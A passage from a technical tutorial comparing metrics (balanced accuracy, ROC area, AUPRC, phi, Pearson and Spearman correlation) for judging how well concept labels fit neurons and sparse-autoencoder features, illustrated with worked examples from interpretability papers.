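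A label can also score highest only because a better one is missing from the candidates. INVERT first labelled one unit "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues then added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, and the label changed to "Chinese text", with a ROC area of 0.99.

### A worked case: neurons for snowy mountains and fences

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, tried to label 64 neurons in an image classifier trained on ten kinds of scene. They used a procedure that Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, had applied to another collection of scenes. In a step called concept induction, a program compares images that activate each neuron strongly with images that activate it weakly or not at all, and searches a hierarchy of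 concepts from Wikipedia for a description that separates the two sets.

To check the labels, Sen Sarma and colleagues collected up to 100 images from Google for each. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of the images in a first batch activated the neuron, and 32 of the 64 labels passed. This rule depends only on recall, so a neuron that is active on nearly everything can pass. They also reported how often each neuron was active on images collected for other labels, which is enough to compute balanced accuracy in the classification direction.

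| Confirmed label | Target images active | Non-target images active | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | 96.20% | 24.58% | 0.86 |
| Crosswalk | 81.25% | 23.42% | 0.79 |
| Snowy mountain (neuron 0) | 95.00% | 52.57% | 0.71 |
| Fence | 98.75% | 77.85% | 0.60 |
| Pole, handrail | 85.00% | 70.35% | 0.57 |

(The paper's text defines the non-target figure as the share of the target images that activate a different neuron. Its results fit the reading used here instead: on the second batch, a neuron's median activation on non-target images is zero exactly when it is active on fewer than half of them.)

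Neuron 0 has a balanced accuracy of ½ × (0.95 + 1 − 0.5257) = 0.71. The crosswalk neuron separates its images from the others much better than the fence neuron does, even though "crosswalk" barely passed the 80% rule and "fence" passed it easily. All 32 confirmed labels have a balanced accuracy between 0.57 and 0.86.

Sen Sarma and colleagues then ran a Mann-Whitney test on the remaining fifth of the images, and 29 of the 32 labels were significant. The test's z-score, which measures how far *U* is from its chance value, can be converted into a ROC area:

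ROC area ≈ ½ + |z| × √((*n*₁ + *n*₀ + 1) ÷ (12*n*₁*n*₀)).

The reported percentages fit 20 target and 1,260 non-target images per neuron. With those counts, neuron 0's z-score of −6.18 gives a ROC area of about 0.90, well above its balanced accuracy of 0.71. The neuron is active on half of the non-target images, but mostly weakly. Its median activation is 5.99 on its target images, snowy mountains, and 0.23 on the rest. Balanced accuracy with a threshold of zero ignores this difference because it counts weak and strong activations the same. "Pole, handrail" was also significant (p = 0.027), but its ROC area is only about 0.64.

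Neither score measures how often an image that activates neuron 0 shows a snowy mountain. If only 1% of the images in a collection showed one, and the rest activated the neuron as often as the non-target images did, fewer than 2% of the images that activate it would show a snowy mountain.

### The case for these scores

That independence from the base rate is useful when the mix of positives and negatives is arbitrary, as it is for images collected by search. In the classification direction, duplicating every input without the concept leaves balanced accuracy and ROC area unchanged. For label A, the same duplication would lower F1 from 0.60 to 0.50, although the unit responds to each kind of input as before.

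But the new negatives have to resemble the old ones. Adding 100,000 inputs with neither concept nor activity raises B's balanced accuracy in the simulation direction from 0.95 to 0.98, while its IoU stays at 0.10. A researcher can therefore raise balanced accuracy by adding easy inputs.

Both scores also have a chance level of 0.5, the average for a label unrelated to the unit, whatever the base rate and activation rate. Bykov and colleagues confirmed this by pairing the output units of two models with random wrong labels. The mean ROC area was 0.50 for both models, while the mean IoU was 0.0077 for one and 0.0007 for the other. Readers can therefore tell that a ROC area of 0.51 is close to chance, but they would need a baseline like this one to interpret an IoU of 0.01.

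When positives and negatives are about equally common, the errors are no longer a tiny fraction of a large class, so either score can reveal a label that is much too broad or too narrow. Some researchers therefore compute balanced accuracy on samples with equal numbers of each, although the result then describes the sample and not the original data.

### Combining the two directions

Since the two directions fail on opposite kinds of label, one remedy is to compute both and take their harmonic mean, much as F1 does with precision and recall:

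combined score = 2*s*₁*s*₂ ÷ (*s*₁ + *s*₂).

In the worked example, A scores 0.80, B 0.70 and C 0.71, so the partial match wins.

Oikarinen and colleagues tried this in an appendix, for both balanced accuracy and ROC area. Both combinations passed their theoretical checks for labels too broad or too narrow, even for very rare concepts. They also tested how consistently each score ranks correct unit-concept pairs above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The units were 1,400 outputs of an ImageNet classifier, including some that stand for broader categories. The labels came either from annotations or from the image-and-text model SigLIP.

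| Score | Annotated labels | SigLIP labels |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, simulation | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy, classification | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Balanced accuracy, combined | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| ROC area, simulation | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| ROC area, classification | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| ROC area, combined | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| F1 or IoU | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Correlation | 0.94 | 0.70 |

Combining the directions improved balanced accuracy with both kinds of label, making it as good as F1 or slightly better. It also improved ROC area with annotated labels, but with SigLIP labels the simulation version alone did better. Both tests used the same classifier, and Oikarinen and colleagues call for a more thorough study before anyone relies on these combinations.

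The combined score still has part of the original problem, because neither half falls much below 0.5 for a label that applies only to inputs where the unit is active. In the worked example, a label that applied to a single active input would get a combined balanced accuracy of 0.67. A label with a precision and recall of 0.3 would get only 0.65, although its F1 score is 0.30 and the single-input label's is 0.002.

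## Compute the area under the precision-recall curve

Precision and recall describe a unit at a single threshold. The precision-recall curve plots one against the other at every threshold, and the area under it (AUPRC) summarizes the curve in one number. AUPRC falls sharply when there are many false positives relative to true positives, even if the area under the ROC curve barely changes. AUPRC can refer to two different scores, depending on whether the unit is used to predict the concept or the concept to predict the unit.

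### Average precision on ten images

Suppose four of ten images show a dog, and a unit has the following activations on all ten. Each row gives the precision and recall if the image in that row and all images above it count as active.

| Rank | Activation | Dog | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 7 | no | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 6 | yes | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4 | no | 0.50 | 0.50 |
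| 5 | 3 | yes | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 6–10 | 0 | one yes, four no | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The usual way to compute the area is *average precision*, which multiplies the precision in each row by the rise in recall since the row before, and adds up the results:

average precision = Σ (*R*ᵢ − *R*ᵢ₋₁) × *P*ᵢ.

Rows without a dog add nothing to the score because recall doesn't rise. Each dog adds a quarter of the precision in its row, so the score is ¼ × (1 + 0.67 + 0.60 + 0.40) = 0.67. Average precision is therefore the mean precision over the inputs that contain the concept, with the threshold set at each input's activation.

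The five images with an activation of zero share a row because no threshold can separate them. Oikarinen and colleagues also use one threshold per distinct value. A program that breaks ties by position in the file would give 0.73 if the dog came first among the five zeros.

The error can be much larger for a sparse-autoencoder feature, which is zero on most inputs. Label B from the worked example covers 10,000 of 100,000 inputs. Suppose the unit is either on or off, and is on for a tenth of B's inputs, with a precision of 1. The rest of B's inputs are tied at zero with every input outside B, so including them lowers precision to the base rate of 0.1. Average precision is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. But if the file lists B's inputs first and the program keeps that order among ties, the score is 1.

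Joining the points of the curve with straight lines also inflates the area. For B, a line from the point where recall is 0.1 and precision is 1 to the point where recall is 1 and precision is 0.1 gives an area of about 0.60. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, show that precision doesn't change linearly as recall rises. They let true and false positives accumulate at a constant rate between two points, which gives a curve that drops steeply and then flattens. For B, the area under this curve is 0.22, close to average precision. In their example, a classifier finds 2% of 433 positives without error but can't separate the rest from the 56,164 negatives. Straight lines give an area of 0.50 instead of the correct 0.031.

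Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, warn that widely used programs produce such discrepancies. It is therefore sensible to test a program on a short list with many ties before trusting it.

### Two scores with the same name

The dog example uses the classification direction, so it ranks the inputs by activation and needs no threshold on the unit. As with ROC area, the simulation direction ranks the inputs by their labels and needs a threshold on the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues call the simulation version "AUPRC" and the classification version "inverse AUPRC".

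| Direction | Truth | What ranks the inputs | Score of a random ranking | Name in Oikarinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | concept labels | activations | base rate | inverse AUPRC |
| Simulation | thresholded activity | concept labels | activation rate | AUPRC |

The simulation version is much simpler than its name suggests when labels are only 0 or 1. All the inputs labelled 1 are tied, and so are all the inputs labelled 0, which leaves a curve with two steps:

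1. Count only the inputs labelled 1. They include a share of the unit's active inputs equal to precision, and the share of them that is active is recall. This step adds precision × recall.
2. Count every input. This brings in the remaining active inputs, a share of 1 − precision, and the share of all inputs that is active is the activation rate. This step adds (1 − precision) × activation rate.

Together, they give

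AUPRC (simulation, binary labels) = precision × recall + (1 − precision) × activation rate.

For a unit that is only on or off, the same reasoning in the classification direction gives an AUPRC of precision × recall + (1 − recall) × base rate. The three labels from the worked example score as follows.

| Label | Precision × recall | Simulation | Classification, on-off unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (partial match) | 0.36 | 0.364 | 0.364 |
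| B (too broad) | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.190 |
| C (too narrow) | 0.10 | 0.109 | 0.100 |

AUPRC ranks A clearly first in both directions, which neither version of balanced accuracy did. B's lead over C in the classification direction comes entirely from B's higher base rate.

For a unit that is rarely active, the simulation score is almost exactly precision times recall. It usually ranks labels in the same order as F1, but it penalizes a gap between precision and recall less. For example, a label with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.2 scores 0.18, while a label with 0.4 for both scores 0.16. Their F1 scores are 0.33 and 0.40, so F1 ranks the second label higher.

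The second term matters for units that are often active. If a unit is active on half of all inputs, a label that covers half of the inputs that activate it and no others scores 0.75, while a label that covers every input scores 0.50, even though both labels have an F1 of 0.67.

Graded labels, such as a model's estimates of how likely each image is to show a dog, restore a full precision-recall curve. Suppose a unit is active on three of ten images, and the model's estimates for those three are 0.97, 0.90 and 0.60. Two of the inactive images have estimates of 0.80 and 0.55, and the other five are below 0.5. Averaging the precision at each active image gives a score of ⅓ × (1 + 1 + 0.75) = 0.92. Rounding the estimates to 0 or 1 would label five images as dogs and lower the score to 0.60, because only three of the five activate the unit.

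AUPRC depends only on the order of the estimates, so a model that is consistently overconfident doesn't change the score. In the test on 1,400 classifier outputs described earlier, Oikarinen and colleagues found that simulation AUPRC and F1 both scored 0.88 with annotated labels. With SigLIP's graded labels, AUPRC scored 0.75 and F1 0.70. But the order can reflect something other than the named concept. If a model is more confident about "animal" for close-up pets than for distant birds, "animal" can score well on a unit that responds only to pets.

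### Common concepts start from a higher score

A random ranking's expected precision equals the base rate at every threshold, so on a large dataset its AUPRC in the classification direction is close to the base rate. A unit that is zero on every input scores exactly the base rate. An AUPRC of 0.40 is therefore no better than chance for a concept present in 40% of inputs, but 400 times the chance level for a concept present in 0.1%.

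The base rate affects the whole curve and not only its chance level. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, studies how precision depends on the ratio of positives to negatives. If a unit is active on a share *h* of the concept's inputs and a share *f* of the others, and the base rate is *b*, then

precision = *bh* ÷ (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With *h* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.01, precision is 0.99 at a base rate of 50%, 0.91 at 10%, 0.48 at 1% and 0.08 at 0.1%, even though the unit's response to each kind of input doesn't change. A researcher who measured *h* and *f* on a balanced sample can also use the formula to predict the curve for the base rate in the original data, provided the sampled negatives are typical.

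The effect can lead to the wrong label. Suppose that 40,000 of 100,000 images show animals, including 100 golden retrievers. A unit responds most strongly to the golden retrievers and to 100 Labradors, evenly mixed. Below those 200 images, its weaker activations slightly favour animals, so three in five of the images that follow are animals until none are left. The classification-direction score is about 0.50 for "golden retriever" and 0.61 for "animal". The 200 images that activate the unit most add only 0.005 to the score for "animal", because they are such a small part of the concept. Almost all of the score comes from activations that few researchers would look at. (Oikarinen and colleagues found that this version of AUPRC did much worse once they added broad categories to the candidates.)

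In the simulation direction, by contrast, "golden retriever" scores 0.501 and "animal" scores 0.005 with a threshold that makes those 200 images active. The chance level here is the activation rate, which is the same for every label. The simulation version therefore suits finding the best label for one unit, while the classification version suits finding the best unit for one concept.

### Correcting for chance

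A simple correction rescales the score so that chance is 0 and a perfect ranking is 1:

corrected score = (average precision − base rate) ÷ (1 − base rate).

In the example, the correction leaves "golden retriever" at about 0.50 and lowers "animal" to 0.35, so the better label now scores higher. But the correction doesn't always reverse the order. If four in five of the images below the top 200 were animals, "animal" would have an average precision of 0.81 and a corrected score of 0.68, still above "golden retriever". The unit's weak activations would then contain real information about animals, which no correction for chance would remove.

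The corrected score can also be negative, and its lower limit depends on the base rate. Even a ranking that puts every positive last has an average precision above zero, because precision equals the base rate once all inputs are counted. The lowest possible average precision is about 0.31 for a concept present in half of the inputs and 0.005 for one present in 1%.

Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, object to the area itself. AUPRC takes the arithmetic mean of precision values, whereas F1 takes a harmonic mean of precision and recall, so the two rest on incompatible scales. They showed experimentally that AUPRC can easily favour models with a lower expected F1. Their alternative replaces both axes with gains:

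precision gain = (precision − *b*) ÷ ((1 − *b*) × precision)

recall gain = (recall − *b*) ÷ ((1 − *b*) × recall)

Each gain is 0 when the original value equals the base rate and 1 when the original value is 1. Converting F1 in the same way gives the arithmetic mean of the precision gain and the recall gain. The area under the new curve therefore reflects an expected F1, unlike the area under the original curve.

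Gains make it easier to compare units for one concept, but gains for different concepts still aren't comparable. In the worked example, the F1 gain is 0.993 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.995 for C. C scores highest even though it misses nine-tenths of the unit's activity, because almost any precision is far above the base rate for a concept present on 0.1% of inputs. Gains would therefore mislead someone choosing between labels for a unit, much as ROC area would in the classification direction.

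### Finding expert units in language models

*Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (Suau et al., 2020) used average precision to find "expert units", neurons whose activations can classify whether a text contains a given concept. It measured the average precision of every neuron for each concept. This is the classification direction, which suits the task because all neurons are scored against the same labels for a given concept and so have the same chance level. Average precision also avoids choosing a threshold for each of the 414,720 units analysed in the language model GPT2-L.

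They then used the highest-ranked neurons to control what the model wrote. For example, they made GPT2-L write about football by fixing the values of 50 units, or 0.012% of the total. The follow-up, *Self-conditioning pre-trained language models* (2021), describes the procedure in more detail. It ranks the units of all layers together by average precision, takes the top *k*, and sets each to the value it typically has when the concept is present. The model needs no retraining or additional parameters.

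The intervention tests whether the units affect the output, which average precision doesn't measure. Average precision also ranks units near the bottom if their activations reliably fall when the concept appears, although these units carry just as much information. Finding them requires scoring the negated activations as well.

### The dispute over ROC area and AUPRC

Many researchers believe that AUPRC is better than ROC area when positives are rare. Davis and Goadrich influentially argued for looking at precision-recall curves in such cases. When negatives are very numerous, many extra false positives barely change the false positive rate, so ROC curves can look too optimistic. On a cancer-detection dataset, two algorithms had similar ROC curves, but their precision-recall curves showed that one was clearly better and that both had much room for improvement.

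Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, add that readers tend to misinterpret specificity, the share of negatives correctly classified. If a concept appears in 0.1% of images, even a specificity of 99% means about ten false positives for each image that has the concept.

ROC and precision-recall curves contain the same information. Davis and Goadrich proved that, on a fixed dataset, one ROC curve is at least as high as another everywhere if and only if the same is true of the precision-recall curves. If one unit has higher precision than another on a concept at every level of recall, it therefore has the larger area under both curves. The two areas can rank units differently only when the curves cross. In an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, one ranking had a ROC area of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, and another had 0.875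 and 0.038. The first ranking placed over half of the positives near the top, which affects AUPRC far more than ROC area.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim that AUPRC is better for rare positives. They searched over 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made it, 167 of them without a citation. Their main argument is a formula for each area. For each positive input, let *t* be its score, *f*(*t*) the share of negatives that score higher, and *q*(*t*) the share of all inputs that score higher. Then

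ROC area = 1 − mean of *f*(*t*)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − *b*) × mean of [*f*(*t*) ÷ *q*(*t*)],

where both means are over the positives. The second formula follows from the first because precision at threshold *t* equals 1 − (1 − *b*)*f*(*t*) ÷ *q*(*t*). On a given dataset *b* is fixed, so the scores rank models differently only because AUPRC divides by *q*(*t*). That share is small near the top of the ranking, so false positives there count for more.

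Among the ten images, the unit twice ranks a non-dog just above a dog, at ranks 2 and 3 and at ranks 4 and 5. Correcting either mistake raises ROC area from 0.71 to 0.75. Correcting the first raises average precision from 0.67 to 0.75, but correcting the second raises it only to 0.70. McDermott and colleagues prove that correcting any such mistake raises ROC area by the same amount, but raises AUPRC more the higher the pair is in the ranking.

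They conclude that the choice between ROC area and AUPRC should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the positives are. They recommend ROC area for comparing models with no particular use in mind, and for uses where missing a positive is a serious mistake. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are a serious mistake and only the top of the ranking will be used, as when chemists choose a few molecules for expensive tests.

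They also warn that AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are more common. In simulations with one group at 5% positives and another at 1%, choosing changes by their effect on AUPRC mainly improved the ranking within the first group, and in one version worsened it within the second. Results were mixed on real datasets with smaller differences between groups, though the bias grew with the difference in base rates. If a unit is tested on "dog" in two image collections, one with many dogs and one with few, a high AUPRC could therefore hide poor performance on the second.

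### What the dispute means for units and concepts

These arguments apply when we compare predictors of the same ground truth, such as in a search for the best unit for one concept (the classification direction) or the best label for one unit (the simulation direction).

The advice of McDermott and colleagues applies directly to finding a unit for a concept. AUPRC is appropriate if a researcher wants strong activations to be reliable signs of the concept, as with expert units. ROC area is more appropriate if the unit should flag possible cases for a later check and miss as few as possible.

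McDermott and colleagues' default, ROC area, works badly for labeling a unit. In the simulation direction, it scores B above A (0.95 against 0.80), whereas AUPRC scores A above B (0.364 against 0.100). People use a label to predict when the unit will be active, and B's predictions of activity would be wrong nine times out of ten. This resembles the cases in which McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC because false positives are harmful.

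Neither side considers comparing labels for one unit in the classification direction, where the ground truth and the base rate change with each label. ROC area tends to favour labels that are too narrow, and AUPRC gives common concepts an advantage. For rare concepts of similar size, AUPRC is safer. The feature that responds strongly to 500 images of dogs and weakly to 500 images of boats has a ROC area of 0.995 for "boat" in a dataset of 100,000 images, but an average precision of only about 0.31. For "dog", both scores are 1. If the candidate labels range from "golden retriever" to "animal", neither score is reliable without the base rates.

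## Compute a correlation on raw or thresholded activations

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. It needs no threshold, has the same value in the classification and simulation directions, and averages 0 for a label unrelated to the unit, however common the concept is. Its main weakness on raw activations is that one very large value can determine the result.

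### Pearson correlation and the difference in means

Pearson correlation, written *r*, takes each input's deviation from the mean activation and from the mean label, multiplies the two, averages the products, and divides by both standard deviations:

*r* = mean of [(*a*ᵢ − mean of *a*) × (*c*ᵢ − mean of *c*)] ÷ (SD of *a* × SD of *c*).

The correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1. Adding a constant to every activation, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves it unchanged. A unit whose activations reliably fall when the concept appears gets a negative *r*, so sorting by absolute value also finds these units, which average precision ranks near the bottom.

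With 0-1 labels, the formula simplifies. Let *b* be the base rate, *m*₁ the mean activation on inputs with the concept, and *m*₀ the mean activation on inputs without it.

1. The labels have a mean of *b* and a standard deviation of √(*b*(1 − *b*)).
2. The top of the fraction equals the mean of *a* × *c* minus the product of the two means. Only inputs with the concept contribute to the mean of *a* × *c*, which is therefore *bm*₁. The mean activation is *bm*₁ + (1 − *b*)*m*₀.
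3. The top is therefore *bm*₁ − *b*[*bm*₁ + (1 − *b*)*m*₀] = *b*(1 − *b*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀).

Dividing by the standard deviations gives

*r* = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) × √(*b*(1 − *b*)) ÷ SD of *a*.

Some studies, including *CoSy*, use the difference *m*₁ − *m*₀ alone as a score. Because it isn't divided by the standard deviation, multiplying a unit's activations by ten also multiplies its score by ten, which makes units hard to compare. The difference also doesn't depend on how common the concept is. In the worked example, if the unit's activation is 1 on its 1,000 active inputs and 0 elsewhere, its standard deviation is 0.0995 and the labels score as follows.

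| Label | Difference in means | √(*b*(1 − *b*)) | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (partial match) | 0.60 | 0.099 | 0.60 |
| B (too broad) | 0.10 | 0.300 | 0.30 |
| C (too narrow) | 0.99 | 0.032 | 0.31 |

The difference in means favours C, as informedness did in the classification direction, because the two are equal for an on-off unit like this one.

Oikarinen and colleagues found the same bias on classifier outputs. With 1,000 single classes as both units and candidates, the difference in means scored 0.9994 at ranking correct pairs above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. After they added 400 broader categories, its score fell to 0.19, while Pearson correlation fell only from 0.9998 to 0.94. This is probably because a unit for "dog" responds about as strongly to one breed as to dogs in general, so the breed gets nearly the same difference in means as the correct label.

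### Phi, also called the Matthews correlation coefficient

If researchers threshold the unit as well, both lists contain only 0s and 1s. Statisticians call the correlation between two such lists the phi coefficient, and machine-learning papers call it the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. The definition that Matthews published in 1975 is identical to Yule's phi of 1912, as *The Dutch Draw* (2022) points out. In terms of the two-by-two table,

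phi = (both × neither − unit only × concept only) ÷ √(active × inactive × present × absent),

where the four numbers under the root are the row and column totals. A, B and C score 0.60, 0.30 and 0.31, as before.

*The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) shows that phi, when positive, is the geometric mean of informedness and markedness, which is informedness with the direction swapped. B has an informedness of 0.91 in the simulation direction and 0.10 in the classification direction, so its phi is the square root of their product, 0.30. Phi therefore combines the two directions, much as the harmonic mean of the two balanced accuracies does, but both of its parts can fall to 0. A label that applies to a single active input has a combined balanced accuracy of 0.67 and a phi of 0.03, while a label with a precision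 and recall of 0.3 has a slightly lower combined balanced accuracy, 0.65, but a phi of 0.29.

For rare concepts, phi is close to the geometric mean of precision and recall. *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall* (2023) proves that phi converges to this score as the "neither" cell grows without limit. The motivation came from object detection, where nearly every possible box in a picture is a true negative and counting them all is difficult. The limit is 0.60 for A and √0.1 ≈ 0.32 for B and C.

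For a rarely active unit with binary labels, phi therefore ranks labels in nearly the same order as AUPRC in the simulation direction. The label with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.2 has a higher phi than the label with 0.4 for both (about 0.42 against 0.40), although its F1 is lower.

Phi is undefined if a row or column of the table is empty, for example when the unit never activates. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, suggest using 0 in most such cases, but 1 if every input falls into a single correct cell. The second rule suits classifiers better than units, because a sparse-autoencoder feature that never activates would count as a perfect match for a concept that never appears. It is safer to leave such pairs out.

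### The ceiling when activation rate and base rate differ

Like IoU, phi can reach 1 only if the unit and the concept cover equally many inputs. Let *s* be the smaller of the activation rate and the base rate, and *l* the larger. The overlap is greatest when the smaller set lies entirely inside the larger one, so that a share *s* of all inputs falls in "both". Since phi is the share in "both" minus the product of the two rates, divided by the two standard deviations, its maximum is

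(*s* − *sl*) ÷ √(*s*(1 − *s*) × *l*(1 − *l*)) = √(*s*(1 − *l*) ÷ (*l*(1 − *s*))).

B and C both reach their ceilings. When both rates are low, the ceiling on phi is close to √(*s* ÷ *l*), the square root of the ceiling on IoU, so a mismatch in size lowers phi less than it lowers IoU. This can change which label a unit gets. For the channel whose active pixels were all blue, with a tenth of them on aeroplanes, IoU narrowly favoured "aeroplane", but phi is 0.21 for "blue" and 0.10 for "aeroplane".

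"Blue" is the better label if the channel responds to blue in general and the top-0.5% rule has cut off most of its activity. If the channel responds only to a particular kind of blue object, "blue" is much too broad, and phi penalizes that error less than IoU does.

### Phi compared with F1 and balanced accuracy

Chicco and Jurman recommend phi over F1 and accuracy because phi is high only if a classifier does well on both positives and negatives. In their clearest example, 91 of 100 people are sick, and a classifier labels 90 of the 91 sick people and all nine healthy people as sick. F1 is 0.95 and accuracy is 0.90, but phi is −0.03.

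The same error can inflate the scores of units that are often active. If a unit is active on 70% of inputs and an unrelated label covers 80%, their expected overlap gives an IoU of 0.60 and a phi of 0. Mu and Andreas matched a language-model neuron to a formula true of most sentence pairs, with an IoU of 0.586, and phi would have shown how much of that score was due to chance.

The objection to F1 is much weaker when positives are rare. In another of Chicco and Jurman's examples, 11 of 100 people are sick, and the classifier finds two of them and wrongly flags one healthy person. F1 is 0.29 and phi is 0.31. Most concepts, and most sparse-autoencoder features, are closer to this case than to the first.

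Chicco and Jurman also compared five classifiers on gene-expression data from 62 people, 40 of whom had colon cancer. F1 was highest for a nearest-neighbour method, which detected 92% of the cancers but correctly classified only 52% of the healthy people. Phi was highest for gradient boosting, which detected 85% of the cancers and correctly classified 69% of the healthy people. They prefer phi's ranking, which makes sense if both classes matter equally. The rankings are weak evidence about the classifiers, because the scores are averages over ten runs with only about 12 test patients each.

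The case against balanced accuracy rests on a formula that follows from the one for *r*:

phi = informedness × √(*b*(1 − *b*) ÷ (*α*(1 − *α*))),

where *α* is the activation rate and informedness is in the classification direction. Chicco and colleagues show that informedness can reach 0.9 while phi is only 0.2. The unit that was active on every image of a class covering 0.1% of the data, and on 1% of all other images, had an informedness of 0.99. Its phi is 0.30.

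But the same formula makes phi depend on the base rate, which is often arbitrary. Chicco and colleagues note that in many medical studies, the share of patients depends on how many healthy controls the researchers recruited, and suggest that it might then be best to ignore phi. They add that no single number can replace the full table, which contains three separate quantities: the base rate and the accuracy on each class.

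Images collected by search have the same problem. The neuron that Sen Sarma and colleagues labelled "snowy mountain" was active on 95% of its target images and 53% of non-target images. Its phi would be 0.48 with equal numbers of target and non-target images, but about 0.1 with 63 non-target images for every target image, the ratio in their second batch.

Changing the base rate can even reverse how two units rank by phi. Suppose one unit is active on 90% of a concept's inputs and 10% of the rest, and another is active on 50% and 0.1%. At a base rate of 50%, phi is 0.80 for the first and 0.58 for the second. At 1%, phi is 0.26 for the first and 0.64 for the second. *Never mind the metrics* (2022) plots lines of equal phi on the axes of a ROC curve and finds that they are ellipses whose shape depends on the base rate.

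Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, propose phi as the standard metric for binary classification. Their 2020 paper recommended phi only where a threshold is available, and otherwise advised looking at both ROC AUC and AUPRC, with more weight on AUPRC. The earlier advice is safer for units, because raw activations come without a threshold and phi changes with the threshold the researcher picks.

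### When large activations should count for more

Raw correlation gives strong activations more weight than weak ones, which is often what a researcher wants. The feature that responds strongly to dogs and weakly to boats had the same F1 for both concepts with a threshold of zero, but in a dataset of 100,000 images its *r* is 0.98 for "dog" and 0.19 for "boat". The correlations reflect the feature's likely influence better than the equal F1 scores do, because the next layer usually multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, so an activation of 5 contributes five times as much as an activation of 1. Magnitude also matters when the labels are predictions of how active a unit will be, such as those Bills and colleagues obtained from GPT-4 on selected text.

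However, a unit with a high *r* can still have very low precision. If a unit's activation is 10 on 100 images of dogs, 0.5 on 10,000 other images, and 0 on the remaining 89,900, its *r* for "dog" is 0.90. Yet 99% of the images that activate the unit don't show a dog, so someone who treated any activity as a sign of a dog would usually be wrong.

The opposite failure comes from extreme values. Suppose 10 of 1,000 inputs carry a concept. A unit activates at 1 on nine of them, at 50 on the tenth and at 0 on all the others. It separates the concept perfectly, so its IoU with a threshold of zero is 1, and so is its AUPRC. For *r*, the mean activation is 5.9 with the concept and 0 without it, and the standard deviation is 1.58:

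*r* = 5.9 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ÷ 1.58 = 0.37.

This happens because *r*² is the share of the activations' variance that the label accounts for. One input produces more than 99% of that variance, but a label that is 1 on all ten inputs that activate the unit has the same value on that input as on the other nine. A label that is 1 only on that input would get an *r* of 0.998, even though it misses the other nine.

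Researchers can reduce the effect by transforming the activations first. Two common transformations are log(1 + activation) and clipping, which replaces every value above a cap with the cap. The results for this unit are as follows:

| Activations used | Label for all ten inputs | Label for the one extreme input |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.37 | 0.998 |
| log(1 + activation) | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Clipped at 5 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
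| Clipped at 2 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| On or off | 1 | 0.31 |

The logarithm and the cap of 5 each roughly double the correct label's score, but the label that is far too narrow still scores higher. Only the lower cap and the on-off version give the correct label the higher score.

Both transformations also require a choice that raw correlation doesn't. Adding 1 before taking the logarithm makes the result depend on the scale of the activations. Multiplying them all by 100 first, for example, would raise the correct label's score from 0.72 to 0.97. A cap has to suit the unit, and for a sparse feature it should be based on the non-zero activations, because a percentile of all activations may well be zero.

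We can't tell from the comparisons in these sources how often extreme values matter in practice. Pearson correlation did best overall when Oikarinen and colleagues tested scores on units with known concepts, but they took the activations after a softmax or sigmoid, which keeps them between 0 and 1, so a value 50 times larger than a typical strong activation could hardly occur. The activations of neurons and sparse-autoencoder features inside a network often have no upper limit. The 18 metrics in the comparison also didn't include a correlation on log or clipped activations.

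### Spearman rank correlation

Spearman correlation replaces each value with its rank and computes Pearson correlation on the ranks. If the highest activation is 50, it ranks only one place above the next-highest, however far apart they are. But most units rarely activate and most concepts rarely appear, so nearly all the ranks belong to inputs with neither, and the order of those inputs is mostly noise.

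The formula for *r* shows how much this matters. If no two activations are equal, the ranks run from 1 to *n* and have a standard deviation of about *n* ÷ √12. The mean rank of inputs with the concept exceeds that of the others by *n* × (ROC area − ½). Substituting both gives

Spearman = (2 × ROC area − 1) × √(3*b*(1 − *b*)).

A unit that ranks every input with the concept above every other input gets the maximum score, which is 0.17 if the concept is present in 1% of inputs, 0.05 if it is present in 0.1%, and 0.85 if it is present in 40%. If "animal" is present in 40% of inputs and "golden retriever" in 0.1%, "animal" would score higher with a ROC area of 0.54, barely better than chance, than "golden retriever" would with a perfect ranking.

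For units that are exactly zero on most inputs, all the zeros instead count as one group, provided that tied values share their average rank. Spearman then equals phi for a unit that is only on or off. Spearman still discards nearly all information about magnitude. For example, the feature with dogs and boats gets 0.71 for "dog" and 0.70 for "boat".

Ties can distort the correlation far more if a program ranks tied values by their position in the file. Zeros near the end of the file then get higher ranks than zeros near the beginning in both lists, so the lists appear to agree. A unit and a label that each cover a random 1% of the inputs, with no overlap, would get a Spearman correlation of about 0.96.

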